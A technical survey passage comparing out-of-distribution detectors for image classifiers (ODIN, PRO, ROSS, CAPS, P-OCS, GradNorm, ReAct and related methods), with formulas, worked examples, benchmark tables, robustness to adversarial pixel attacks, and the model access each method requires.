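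The temperature T separately affects how the score ranks images. At T = 1, MSP depends mainly on the gap between the largest logit and its closest rivals. As T grows, the ranking approaches one based on the largest logit minus the average of the others. Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and trucks gives a dog photograph logits of 10, 8 and 0, and an OOD image logits of 6, 3 and 3. At T = 1, the OOD image wrongly scores higher than the dog, at 0.91 against 0.88. At T = 1000, both scores are close to one third, but the dog scores higher, at 0.3347 against 0.3340. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real images. A dog's logits were high for cats and low for trucks, while the smaller logits of an OOD image were close together. Raising T above about 100 made little further difference.

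A Taylor expansion shows what the pixel step adds. For small ε,

log S(x′; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + g · (x′ − x) = log S(x; T) + ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

The second equality holds because each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its own gradient, so every term in the product is positive. The gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Suppose two images both score 0.60, their absolute gradients sum to 50 and 20, and ε is 0.0014. Their scores rise to about 0.64 and 0.62, so the step separates them.

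The expansion shows that images with steeper scores gain more, but the evidence that ID images have steeper scores comes from experiments. Liang and colleagues measured larger gradients on CIFAR-10 images than on most OOD images, and the difference remained when they compared images with the same softmax score. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports the same tendency for a network trained to output a separate confidence estimate. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

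### How much the perturbation contributes

In its published results, ODIN reduced FPR95 on crops from TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet, a convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. This reduction combines the effects of temperature and perturbation.

Another experiment by Liang and colleagues helps separate the effects of temperature and perturbation. They tuned T and ε on one OOD dataset and tested the detector on others. Tuning on crops from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, gave a best ε of zero, so those settings use only temperature. Tuning on the other datasets gave T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014. The table shows FPR95 for the same DenseNet.

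| OOD test set | MSP | Temperature alone | Temperature and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement. The perturbation then removes about a third to just over half of the remaining errors on four test sets, but it adds errors on the cropped LSUN images.

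The perturbation can also improve detection without temperature scaling. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature for detecting random noise was 1, which leaves the softmax unchanged. The perturbation alone reduced FPR95 on uniform noise from 88.3% to 0.5%. Noise is an easy case, though, and ODIN as a whole only slightly improved detection of near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, AUROC rose from 89.0% to 89.8%. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 76.1% to 76.7%.

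Later work often found no benefit from the perturbation. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) used ODIN as a baseline for GradNorm, their gradient-based detector. On ImageNet the perturbation gave no further improvement, so they set ε to zero. Their ODIN baseline therefore used only temperature scaling, and it reached an AUROC of 82.6%, compared with 79.3% for MSP. The energy score, which needs neither a large temperature nor a perturbation, reached 82.7%.

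*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested the same kind of pixel step with three detectors, including ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. The step improved OOD detection when the OOD images were house numbers. On LSUN, TinyImageNet and a third set of photographs, the best step size was zero for every detector. Larger steps also made all three detectors worse at finding the classifier's mistakes. ODIN's perturbation had originally helped on LSUN and TinyImageNet, so its benefit evidently depends on the network as well as on the OOD data. Liang and colleagues had tuned ε on OOD images, whereas *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses it using ID data alone.

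### PRO searches for lower confidence

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reversed ODIN's direction. Their method, Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), starts with an output-based score S, such as MSP, and looks for its lowest value near the image:

S*(x) = min S(x + δ), where no pixel changes by more than ε

If the score of an OOD image falls further than that of an ID image, the minimum separates them better than the original score. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so PRO takes K small steps down the gradient:

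xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − ε · sign(∇S(xₜ₋₁))

PRO scores the original image and the perturbed image after each step, then keeps the lowest score because a step can overshoot. Chen and colleagues found that large steps raised the scores of many OOD images even though the gradient pointed toward lower values. On CIFAR-10, PRO with MSP uses three steps of 0.0003 each.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect ID scores to stay high under perturbation in networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Such training limits the loss on each training image under the worst small change. If this worst-case loss averages less than L over ID images, the lowest MSP near an ID image averages more than exp(−L). With L = 0.2, for example, it averages more than about 0.82. No such bound applies to OOD images, but this alone doesn't mean their scores will fall, so the argument also relies on measurements. In a robust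 CIFAR-10 network, the same perturbation shifted OOD scores more than ID scores, and a standard network showed the same tendency.

This appears to contradict ODIN, which relies on ID images responding more. Part of the explanation is that softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1. In a two-class network, a gap of 7 between the logits gives an MSP of 0.999 and a gap of 3 gives 0.953. If a perturbation shrinks both gaps by 1, the first MSP falls by less than 0.002 and the second by 0.072, so the more confident image looks much more stable. This difference cannot improve detection by itself because it leaves the ranking of the images unchanged. PRO helps only if some OOD images fall below ID images that they outscored before the perturbation.

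The two papers also made different comparisons. Liang and colleagues compared gradients at equal scores, while Chen and colleagues compared ID and OOD images as whole groups, and ID images usually have higher scores. This difference explains only part of the conflict. If the score were always steeper around ID images than around OOD images with the same score, PRO's small downward steps would tend to lower ID scores more and make detection worse. PRO's success on CIFAR-10 suggests that whether the score is steeper around ID images depends on the network and dataset.

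The table gives average AUROC over six OOD test sets for a standard CIFAR-10 network and for one known to be robust to common image corruptions.

| Detector | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| ODIN | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| GEN | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| k-nearest neighbors | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| PRO with MSP | 90.1% | 91.6% |
| PRO with GEN | 91.8% | 95.0% |

On the standard network, PRO with GEN came close to the nearest-neighbor score without using any training features. On the robust network, it was clearly the best of these detectors. PRO raised GEN's average AUROC by 2.9 points on that network, but by only 0.1 to 0.5 points on three other robust CIFAR-10 networks.

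ODIN did worse than MSP on both networks. Chen and colleagues explain that ODIN raises the confidence of near-OOD images, while many ID images are already near maximum confidence and can't rise much. ODIN also uses a different temperature from MSP, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop in performance comes from perturbing the pixels.

PRO's advantage shrank as the number of classes grew. On a standard CIFAR-100 network, PRO raised GEN's near-OOD AUROC only from 81.31% to 81.36%. On a standard ImageNet network, it raised MSP's from 76.0% to 76.9% but lowered GEN's from 76.9% to 76.6%. Activation reshaping worked best overall on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues found that a perturbation of fixed size shifted ID scores more in networks with more classes, which removes the difference between ID and OOD shifts that PRO depends on.

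### ROSS measures stability under random noise

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues propose, does not use gradients. It adds random noise to the image and measures both the typical score and how much the scores vary:

1. Make N noisy copies of the image, usually 25, and compute an output-based or other base score for each.
2. Take the median score, M.
3. Compute the median absolute deviation, D, which is the median distance of the scores from M. Large values of D mean that the score is unstable.
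4. Combine the two using a threshold τ, set so that 95% of held-out ID images have a median score above it:

   S(x) = min(τ, M) + max(0, M − τ) · (1 + λ/D)

The constant λ controls the size of the stability bonus and is usually 0.05. Suppose τ = 0.80 and five noisy copies of one image score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.99. The median is 0.92, and the scores differ from it by 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.07, so D = 0.01 and the final score is 0.80 + 0.12 × 6 = 1.52. A second image has the same median but D = 0.07, which gives a final score of about 1.01. A third has a median of 0.40, which is below τ, so its final score is 0.40 regardless of how stable its scores are.

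The threshold is there because some OOD images have low but very stable scores. Stoica and colleagues suggest that the network barely responds to these images. Without the threshold, a bonus for stability would make them look familiar. The threshold does not protect against OOD images on which the network is both confident and stable, as Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts it will be for inputs far enough from the training data.

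The bonus doesn't change the score of an image whose median is below τ, and it can only raise the score of one whose median is above τ. It therefore never moves an image across τ and changes only the order of the images above τ.

On CIFAR-10 with GEN as the base score, instability alone had an average AUROC of 70.45%, compared with 83.73% for the median score and 84.72% for ROSS. The median score and ROSS differed more in FPR95, at 53.79% and 45.77% respectively. Dividing the median by the deviation gave an AUROC of 39.02%, worse than chance. Instability alone had a higher AUROC than the median score on house numbers (78.2% versus 76.3%), but it reached only 61.1% on textures.

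The one-point improvement in AUROC did not extend to other base scores. With MSP, ROSS had almost the same AUROC as the median but a lower FPR95 (43.98% against 47.25%). With energy, ROSS had a lower AUROC than the median (84.4% against 87.5%) but a better FPR95 (46.0% against 53.1%). With fDBD, which estimates how far an image's feature lies from the classifier's decision boundaries, AUROC was 0.15 points lower and FPR95 hardly changed. Adding noise also hurt performance, since plain GEN without noise had scored 90.3% in Chen and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark.

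Results on larger problems contradict the idea behind the bonus. With GEN, instability alone had an AUROC of 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. Both are well below 50%, so the noise usually disturbed ID images more than OOD ones. This barely affected ROSS because the median score dominated its result. ROSS reached 69.83% on CIFAR-100, against 69.85% for the median alone, and 84.21% on ImageNet, against 84.18%.

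### Attacks on the detector

ROSS's main purpose is to resist deliberate attacks. An attacker can slightly alter an ID image to lower its score so that the detector rejects it, or an OOD image to raise its score so that the detector accepts it. Stoica and colleagues tested both attacks, allowing each pixel to change by at most 2, 4 or 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

A detector that moves all scores in one direction tends to resist only one of these attacks. If an attacker has already pushed the scores of ID images close to the lowest values nearby, PRO's search lowers them little further. It still lowers the scores of unaltered OOD images, which restores some of the gap. If the attacker instead raises OOD scores to a flat peak, PRO's small steps barely reduce them but still lower the scores of unaltered ID images. ODIN moves scores upward, so it helps against attacks that raise OOD scores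 and does harm against attacks that lower ID scores.

The table gives average AUROC for a CIFAR-100 network under both attacks.

| Detector | ID scores lowered, limit 4 | OOD scores raised, limit 4 | ID scores lowered, limit 8 | OOD scores raised, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.4% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| ODIN | 27.8% | 31.4% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| fDBD | 32.9% | 30.4% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
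| PRO with fDBD | 38.8% | 28.4% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 57.1% | 58.5% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

PRO did better than fDBD against the first attack and worse against the second, while ODIN showed the opposite pattern relative to MSP. The asymmetry was weaker on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 4, PRO raised GEN's AUROC from 52.4% to 71.9% when the attack lowered ID scores and from 24.1% to 41.3% when it raised OOD scores. A directional method can therefore give some protection against both attacks, but not reliably.

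ROSS's random noise has no preferred direction, and its results were nearly the same under both attacks. On CIFAR-100, it was far more robust than the other detectors, but its AUROC of 57% to 58% was only slightly better than chance. With a limit of 8, its AUROC fell below chance, which means it usually scored OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. On CIFAR-10, ROSS with fDBD kept an AUROC of about 74% at the middle limit and 59% at the highest.

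It isn't clear how much of this robustness comes from measuring stability. The attack tests compare ROSS with the base scores, ODIN and PRO, but not with the median score alone, and on unattacked CIFAR-100 images the bonus made almost no difference. Adding more noise gives more protection against attacks but worsens detection on ordinary images. For ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% under the strongest attack that raised OOD scores. With noise of 0.1, the figures were 84.7% and 54.3%.

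Most of these attacks targeted the base score, not the complete ROSS procedure. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the random noise, but it was weaker than the standard attack, leaving AUROC about three points higher. They ran this test on CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies, so it does not rule out stronger attacks designed for ROSS.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested detectors on images altered to mislead the classifier, without adapting the attacks to the detectors. Their own detector, TriScore, combines an energy score with two measures of fragility. The first compares the class probabilities for the original image with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped one. The second estimates how far the image's feature would have to move before the favored class lost its lead. It divides the lead by the size of its gradient, which avoids PRO's repeated search.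 Compared with 15 other detectors, TriScore had the highest average AUROC on each of four ImageNet networks, and it ranked first in 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and network. The tests do not cover an attacker who knows how TriScore works and targets all three signals at once.

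## Perturbing activations and using gradients

A pixel may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, so a small change in pixel values can't be interpreted apart from its effect on the score. In a network's later layers, however, activations for images of the same class tend to lie close together, and some directions correspond to recognizable properties such as a texture or a body part. A detector that perturbs these activations can therefore choose a change with a known meaning, such as adding whatever is typical of the predicted class. It also needs to rerun only the layers after the change.

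### CAPS adds what is typical of the predicted class

*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to medical images with a detector called CAPS (class-conditioned activation perturbations). CAPS works on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and gather information from all of them into one vector, the class token. The output layer uses this vector to make its prediction.

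To find meaningful directions, CAPS uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions:

h ≈ b₀ + Σᵢ sᵢ(h) dᵢ

The vectors dᵢ are the learned directions, and each latent sᵢ(h) measures how strongly direction i is present in h. Training minimizes the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the size of the latents, which drives most of them to zero. This is meant to make each direction represent one concept, but the training does not guarantee it.

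CAPS has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the class-token activations at the final layer.
2. For each class, average every latent over the training images of that class and keep the 20 latents with the highest averages.
3. Add up the 20 corresponding directions and scale the sum to length one. The result is the class direction v.
4. For a new image with predicted class c, add βv to the activation h, where β sets the strength of the perturbation, and rerun the rest of the network.
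5. Use the change in the predicted class's logit as the score:

   Δz_c = z_c(h + βv) − z_c(h)

A large change in the logit counts as a sign of novelty. An ID image should already have many of the properties typical of its class, so adding more should change the logit little. The logit should change more for an OOD image that lacks these properties.

### The role of LayerNorm

In a vision transformer, a step called LayerNorm comes between h and the output layer. It subtracts the mean of the entries of h and divides by their standard deviation σ. Call the result u, the number of entries d, and the output weights of the predicted class w. Chhetri and colleagues derive a first-order formula for small β, which simplifies to

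Δz_c ≈ (β/σ) · [(w − w̄)·v − (u·v)(w·u)/d]

where w̄ is the average entry of w. The first term in the brackets depends only on the predicted class. The second depends on the image, through its alignment with the class direction (u·v) and its logit before the output layer adds a constant (w·u). LayerNorm gives u the same length for every image, so an activation that already points along v has little room to move further that way. Without LayerNorm, the change would be βw·v, the same for every image with that predicted class.

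Suppose d = 100, β = 1, σ = 1, the first term is 2, and two images both have w·u = 20. If the first image has an alignment of 6, its logit rises by 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. If the second has an alignment of 1, its logit rises by 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so CAPS ranks it as more novel even though the original logits are equal. If the second image instead had σ = 3, its logit would rise by only 0.6, and CAPS would rank it as more familiar than the first. On tissue images, Chhetri and colleagues found that alignment was usually higher for ID images, as the method requires.

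### Three medical tests

Chhetri and colleagues tested CAPS on three sets of images:

- **Kvasir-v2** contains endoscopy images. Three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract were ID and five other classes were OOD.
- **Retinal scans** of normal eyes and of eyes with abnormal blood vessel growth were ID. Scans showing diabetic macular edema or drusen (deposits under the retina) were OOD.
- **Histopathology** consists of microscope images of colorectal tissue. Two cancer-related tissue classes were OOD and the rest were ID.

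Each cell in the table gives AUROC and then FPR95.

| Detector | Kvasir-v2 | Retinal scans | Histopathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 79.58% / 55.38% | 93.67% / 24.80% | 95.28% / 23.17% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.10% / 40.68% | 90.24% / 28.45% | 93.53% / 26.44% |
| ViM | 82.64% / 40.74% | 89.79% / 28.72% | 93.56% / 25.67% |
| Energy | 63.64% / 67.90% | 83.84% / 38.08% | 93.41% / 23.74% |
| Energy with ReAct | 63.62% / 67.64% | 84.90% / 36.33% | 93.41% / 23.74% |
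| ODIN | 63.13% / 75.18% | 82.98% / 39.01% | 91.17% / 27.53% |
| GradNorm | 54.47% / 78.62% | 82.92% / 42.91% | 88.78% / 33.20% |

CAPS was clearly the best of these detectors on retinal scans. It also came first on histopathology, but its FPR95 was only about half a point lower than the energy score's, which needs neither an SAE nor a perturbation. On Kvasir-v2 it did much better than ODIN and GradNorm but worse than Mahalanobis and ViM.

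Chhetri and colleagues suggest that the Kvasir-v2 training set was too small for the SAE to learn good concepts. It had only 2,400 images, compared with 63,520 retinal scans and 75,237 tissue images in the other two datasets. Their explanation is plausible because an SAE has to learn a large set of directions, while the Mahalanobis detector estimates only class means and one covariance matrix. Performance on Kvasir-v2 also varied noticeably with β and the number of latents per class, but was stable on the other two datasets.

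However, the SAE for Kvasir-v2 was pretrained on a large separate collection of endoscopy images, so it did not lack endoscopy images in general. The three tests also differ in organ, type of novelty and pretrained backbone, any of which could affect the result. Training CAPS on 2,400 of the retinal scans would separate these causes, but Chhetri and colleagues do not report this experiment.

### Do the directions have a clinical meaning?

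Chhetri and colleagues showed a clinician groups of images that strongly activated the same latent. Each group also included an outlier, an image that the classifier had confidently assigned to the same class even though it barely activated the latent. The clinician did not know which image was the outlier. Chhetri and colleagues report that the clinician consistently found shared features in the groups, such as the opening of the pylorus or the appendix, and picked out the OOD images.

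The review is evidence that some latents respond to features a doctor can recognize, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because it had one reviewer and the paper gives no counts. The researchers had also selected the outliers for low activation, so the review cannot show that OOD images usually lack these features. Some of the shared features were bile and fecal staining, which may accompany a landmark in this dataset without defining it. The review also examined latents one at a time, whereas CAPS adds 20 directions together.

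Results on ordinary photographs suggest that class features in OOD images are more often weakened than missing. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an SAE on the class token of an ImageNet vision transformer. When the classifier mislabeled photographs of plants outside the ImageNet classes as plant pots, the photographs activated the latents typical of plant pots and hardly activated those of an unrelated class. The activation was weaker than for real plant pots and more evenly spread over the latents. CAPS can still work here because it needs only a difference in alignment. But the classifier's mistake then has a basis in class features, contrary to the claim that its confidence lacks concepts.

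Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of meaning in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They had GPT-5.5 name the concept behind each SAE latent from the images that activated it most, then judge whether the strongest concepts for a new image matched what it showed. Across 200 ID images and 200 images from each of two kinds of shift, the concepts matched ID images more often, especially in later layers. They caution that mismatches in those layers may result from differences that arise earlier. The absolute rates of agreement are probably too high, because GPT-5.5 judged its own labels and was told to reject only clear mismatches.

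Both groups also built detectors that use the latents without perturbing anything. Oh and colleagues' detector compares how activation is distributed over a class's main latents with the average distribution for that class. Its average AUROC was 87.26%, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance's 87.18%, but its FPR95 was lower (40.96% against 44.43%). Karmacharya and colleagues' detector compares the latents at several layers with the average latents of the predicted class. On a vision transformer and eight sets of new classes, its average AUROC was 92.4%, against 89.4% for the Mahalanobis distance.

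### P-OCS perturbs the unusual part of a feature

ViM measures the residual, the part of a feature that lies outside the main directions of the training features. P-OCS (perturbations in the orthogonal complement subspace), which Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, perturbs this part and leaves the rest alone. It has four steps:

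1. Find the main directions of variation in the ID features.
2. Subtract the average ID feature from a new feature, and let r be the part of the result outside the main directions.
3. Multiply r by a random matrix A, which stretches, shrinks and partly rotates it.
4. Use the distance that the feature has moved as the OOD score.

With one perturbation, the score is

s = ‖Ar − r‖ = ‖(A − I)r‖

where I is the identity matrix. The score depends on the feature only through r. If A simply halved every entry of r, the score would be half the length of r and would rank images exactly as the length does. A random A gives some directions more weight than others, but nothing in the method makes those directions more informative. P-OCS also never passes the changed feature to the output layer. It measures the size of a perturbation that the method itself applied, and not a response by the network.

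On photographs of skin diseases, P-OCS had an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0% with features from the last layer before the classifier. AUROC was between 64% and 88% with features from earlier layers. Perturbations after the first made no difference. On ImageNet, P-OCS ranked above three baselines, each of which combined ReAct with one other method: MSP, energy or the Mahalanobis distance.

The evidence that the perturbation itself helps is a comparison with a version that has no perturbation steps. Huang, Deng and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR95 of 42.04% for that version, but these figures are incompatible. An FPR95 of 42.04% means that 42.04% of the OOD images score as more familiar than the least familiar 5% of the ID images. This alone puts 2.1% of all ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order, so the AUROC could be at most 97.9%. The formula also gives every image a score of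 zero when there are no steps, so the figures must come from some other score. A comparison with the length of r would be more informative, but the baselines included neither that nor ViM.

### GradNorm measures sensitivity to the weights

A detector can also use the effect of changes to the network's weights. GradNorm, the detector of Huang, Geng and Li, uses the gradient to measure how fast the output would change with an infinitesimal change in the output layer's weights, without changing them.

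GradNorm needs some quantity whose change it can measure, and it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over the C classes to the softmax probabilities:

D = −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ − log C

D is zero when all classes are equally likely and grows as the prediction becomes more confident. The score is the sum of the absolute values of D's gradients with respect to each weight in W. If every weight moved by a small ε in the direction that increases D, D would rise by about ε times the score. ODIN's gain has the same form, with pixels in place of weights.

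For an ordinary linear output layer, the score simplifies. At temperature 1, the derivative of D with respect to logit zₖ is pₖ − 1/C. The weight that connects feature entry hᵢ to logit zₖ changes that logit at the rate hᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient for that weight is

∂D/∂Wₖᵢ = (pₖ − 1/C) hᵢ

Every gradient is a product of an output part and a feature part, so the sum of their absolute values splits into two factors:

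S(x) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) · (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|) = U · V

U is the total size of the feature, and V measures how far the prediction is from uniform. For example, if h = (3, 1) and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then U = 4, V = 0.8 and the score is 3.2. The four gradient magnitudes, 1.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4, add up to the same number.

On an ImageNet network, U alone had an average AUROC of 74.65%, V alone had 81.66%, and GradNorm had 86.31%, so the two factors complement each other. GradNorm also reduced FPR95 to 54.70%, from 71.03% for energy. But its AUROC tended to fall with model size, from 84.6% on one of the smaller networks in the same family to 78.9% on the widest.

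The factorization also explains why the choice of D matters. If GradNorm instead used the ordinary training loss, with the predicted class as the label, the output factor would be 2(1 − pₘₐₓ), where pₘₐₓ is the largest probability. This factor is small when the prediction is confident. ID images tend to have larger features but more confident predictions, so their larger feature factor would be multiplied by a smaller output factor. Huang, Geng and Li tried this version and found that it separated ID from OOD images far less well.

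### Whether the gradient is necessary

The factorization lets us compute GradNorm exactly from h and p, without a gradient. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) tested whether other products of a feature term and an output term worked as well. The table gives average AUROC on six pairings of small datasets (two digit datasets and CIFAR-10) and on four OOD test sets for ImageNet.

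| Score | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| V alone | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| GradNorm (U × V) | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Energy alone | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| U × energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |

The output term alone beat GradNorm on the small datasets. On ImageNet, multiplying energy by feature size beat GradNorm on all four test sets. Replacing U with a different measure of feature size raised the average to 91.7%, but this figure is too optimistic because Igoe and colleagues chose the measure using the test data.

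Feature size is not a reliable signal by itself. Multiplying V by U raised AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, but lowered it from 81.1% to 73.5% with house numbers as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data. On an ImageNet vision transformer, Oh and colleagues measured an AUROC of 46.52% for GradNorm, which is below chance, while MSP reached 81.03% on the same network. This suggests feature size ranked the images wrongly there, as it did for some of Müller and Hein's networks.

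Gradients for earlier layers do not reduce to h and p, so they could contain additional information, but including them made detection worse. When GradNorm used gradients from the whole network, its AUROC on ImageNet fell from 86.3% to 81.1%. Igoe and colleagues also designed a score that measures how much the network would have to change to fit a new image while still fitting one training image from each class. If OOD images required new features, gradients from the whole network should have helped, but they gave an average AUROC of 78.7%, against 92.5% for the last layer alone. Igoe and colleagues conclude that existing gradient methods provide no benefit over simpler calculations, though they leave open whether gradients contain other useful information.

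### Gradient Short-Circuit removes sensitive entries

*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to h, zeroes the 5% of entries in h with the largest gradients, and computes the energy score from the altered logits. The idea is that an OOD image's high confidence may come from a few entries that happen to match a class, while an ID image's confidence comes from more of them. The method approximates the altered logits to first order, which avoids running the later layers again.

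When h feeds directly into a linear output layer, the first-order approximation is exact and the gradient is the predicted class's row of W. The gradient is therefore identical for all images with the same predicted class, so the method removes the same entries from all of them.

On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Gradient Short-Circuit had an average FPR95 of 7.9%, compared with 26.6% for energy. Its ImageNet comparison on ResNet-50 is less reliable, because several of the baseline figures repeat those for MobileNet. For example, the comparison lists ReAct's FPR95 on iNaturalist as 42.40%, but ReAct's own paper reports 20.38% for ResNet-50. Compared with the published ReAct figures, Gradient Short-Circuit does better on iNaturalist and textures but worse on the two scene datasets.

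### ReAct clips large activations

ReAct's starting point is a pattern that Sun, Guo and Li (2021) describe in *ReAct*. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average activation was nearly the same for every entry of h when the images were ID. For OOD images it varied much more, and a few entries were very large. These large entries can raise the logits and make an unfamiliar image look familiar. ReAct limits every entry to a maximum c:

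h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

It then computes the logits from h̄ and applies an output-based score, usually energy. The standard choice of c is the 90th percentile of ID activations.

Suppose a logit is the sum of four activations, which are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 for an ID image and 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for an OOD image. Both logits are 3.4. Capping each activation at c = 1 leaves the ID logit at 3.4 and lowers the OOD logit to 1.4.

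On ResNet-50, clipping reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43% and raised AUROC from 86.17% to 92.95%. It also lowered classification accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the original activations for the prediction. With the threshold at the 65th percentile, clipping removed so much of the ID signal that FPR95 rose to 74.62%, worse than with no clipping. The benefit was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 fell only from 35.60% to 32.91%.

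Sun, Guo and Li trace the large activations partly to batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages and variances from the training data. These statistics don't fit OOD images. When the researchers substituted statistics computed from the OOD images, the unusual pattern disappeared. This supports their explanation, but it isn't a practical fix because it requires a batch of images already known to be OOD. Networks with two other kinds of normalization showed a similar pattern, so batch normalization cannot be the only cause.

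### ASH, SCALE and DICE

Three related methods also change the calculation before computing an output-based score:

- **ASH** sets the smaller activations of each image to zero, often most of them. One version then enlarges the remaining activations by a factor exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the activations before and after pruning.
- **SCALE** uses the same kind of factor but removes nothing. It multiplies every activation by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₂ is now the sum of the largest activations only.
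- **DICE** changes the weights. It estimates how much each weight in the output layer contributes on average to the logits of ID images, keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the others to zero.

SCALE's factor depends on how concentrated the activations are. If an image has activations of 3, 3, 2 and 2 and s₂ sums the top two, the factor is exp(10/6), or about 5.3. For activations of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it is exp(10/9), or about 3.0. SCALE therefore enlarges the logits less when a few activations dominate, a pattern that Sun, Guo and Li found in OOD images. This pattern may not hold in other architectures, and the ranking of reshaping methods varies accordingly.

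All four methods are borderline cases of perturbation because they score the altered output rather than the size of the change. In the ReAct example, the logit after clipping is 3.4 for the ordinary image and 1.4 for the OOD image, and clipping changes them by 0 and 2 respectively, so both measures flag the OOD image. But an ordinary image that is hard to classify might have activations of 0.3 throughout, which give a logit of 1.2 both before and after clipping. ReAct would score this image lower than the OOD image, while a detector based on the size of the change would accept it because clipping had no effect.

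ODIN also scores an altered output, but it perturbs each image using the gradient at that image, so its score includes the network's local sensitivity. ReAct applies the same activation limit to every image, and DICE uses the same reduced set of weights throughout, so each is equivalent to computing an ordinary output-based score from a slightly different classifier. ASH and SCALE adapt to each image, but they use only the sizes of its activations and don't measure how the output responds to small changes.

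## What access, data and computation each method needs

Clipping an activation or adding a direction to it requires access to the network's internals. Many people use a network only through an API, which accepts an input and returns an output. Others download a trained network without its training data. Each group can run only some of the detectors.

### Requirements by method

The table describes the basic version of each method. It omits the held-out ID images that every method needs for setting the threshold.

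| Method | Logits | Reads activations | Changes activations | Gradients | Kept from training data | Class labels | OOD tuning data | Extra runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes | No | No | No | Nothing | No | No | 0 |
| Mahalanobis | No | Yes | No | No | Class means and covariance | Yes | Only for its additions | 0 |
| k-nearest neighbors | No | Yes | No | No | Training features | No | Optional, for k | 0 |
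| ODIN | Yes | No | No | Yes | Nothing | No | Yes, as published | 1, plus a backward pass |
| ROSS with MSP | No, only probabilities | No | No | No | Nothing | No | Optional, for the noise level | 25 |
| GradNorm | No, only probabilities | Yes, or gradients | No | Yes, or activations | Nothing | No | No | 0 |
| ReAct | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One clipping limit | No | Optional, for the limit | Output layer only |
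| CAPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One direction per class | Yes | Optional, for the strength | Last steps only |

A method's family does not reliably predict the access it needs. ROSS, ODIN and CAPS are all perturbation-based, but ROSS needs only repeated queries when it uses an output-based score, ODIN needs gradients with respect to the pixels, and CAPS needs labeled training images, a trained SAE and the ability to change activations. The density-based Mahalanobis detector needs features and ID statistics, and it needs gradients only when used with its original input perturbation.

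ReAct and CAPS change activations, but they don't always need write access to the network. ReAct clips h just before a linear output layer, so anyone who can read h and knows W and b can compute the altered logits separately. The same applies to CAPS, which changes an activation that then passes only through LayerNorm and the output layer. Write access matters when a service returns features but keeps its output weights private. CAPS needs its SAE only during preparation, because the class directions stay the same for every new image.

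### An API that returns only probabilities

A user who sees only the softmax probabilities can compute MSP or GEN and run ROSS on top of either. The user cannot compute the energy score or the largest logit, because adding a constant to every logit changes both but leaves the probabilities the same. Mahalanobis, nearest neighbors, ReAct, GradNorm and CAPS need access to the network's internals.

Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024), in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, also count temperature scaling among the methods that require logits. In principle, the full set of probabilities is enough:

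exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

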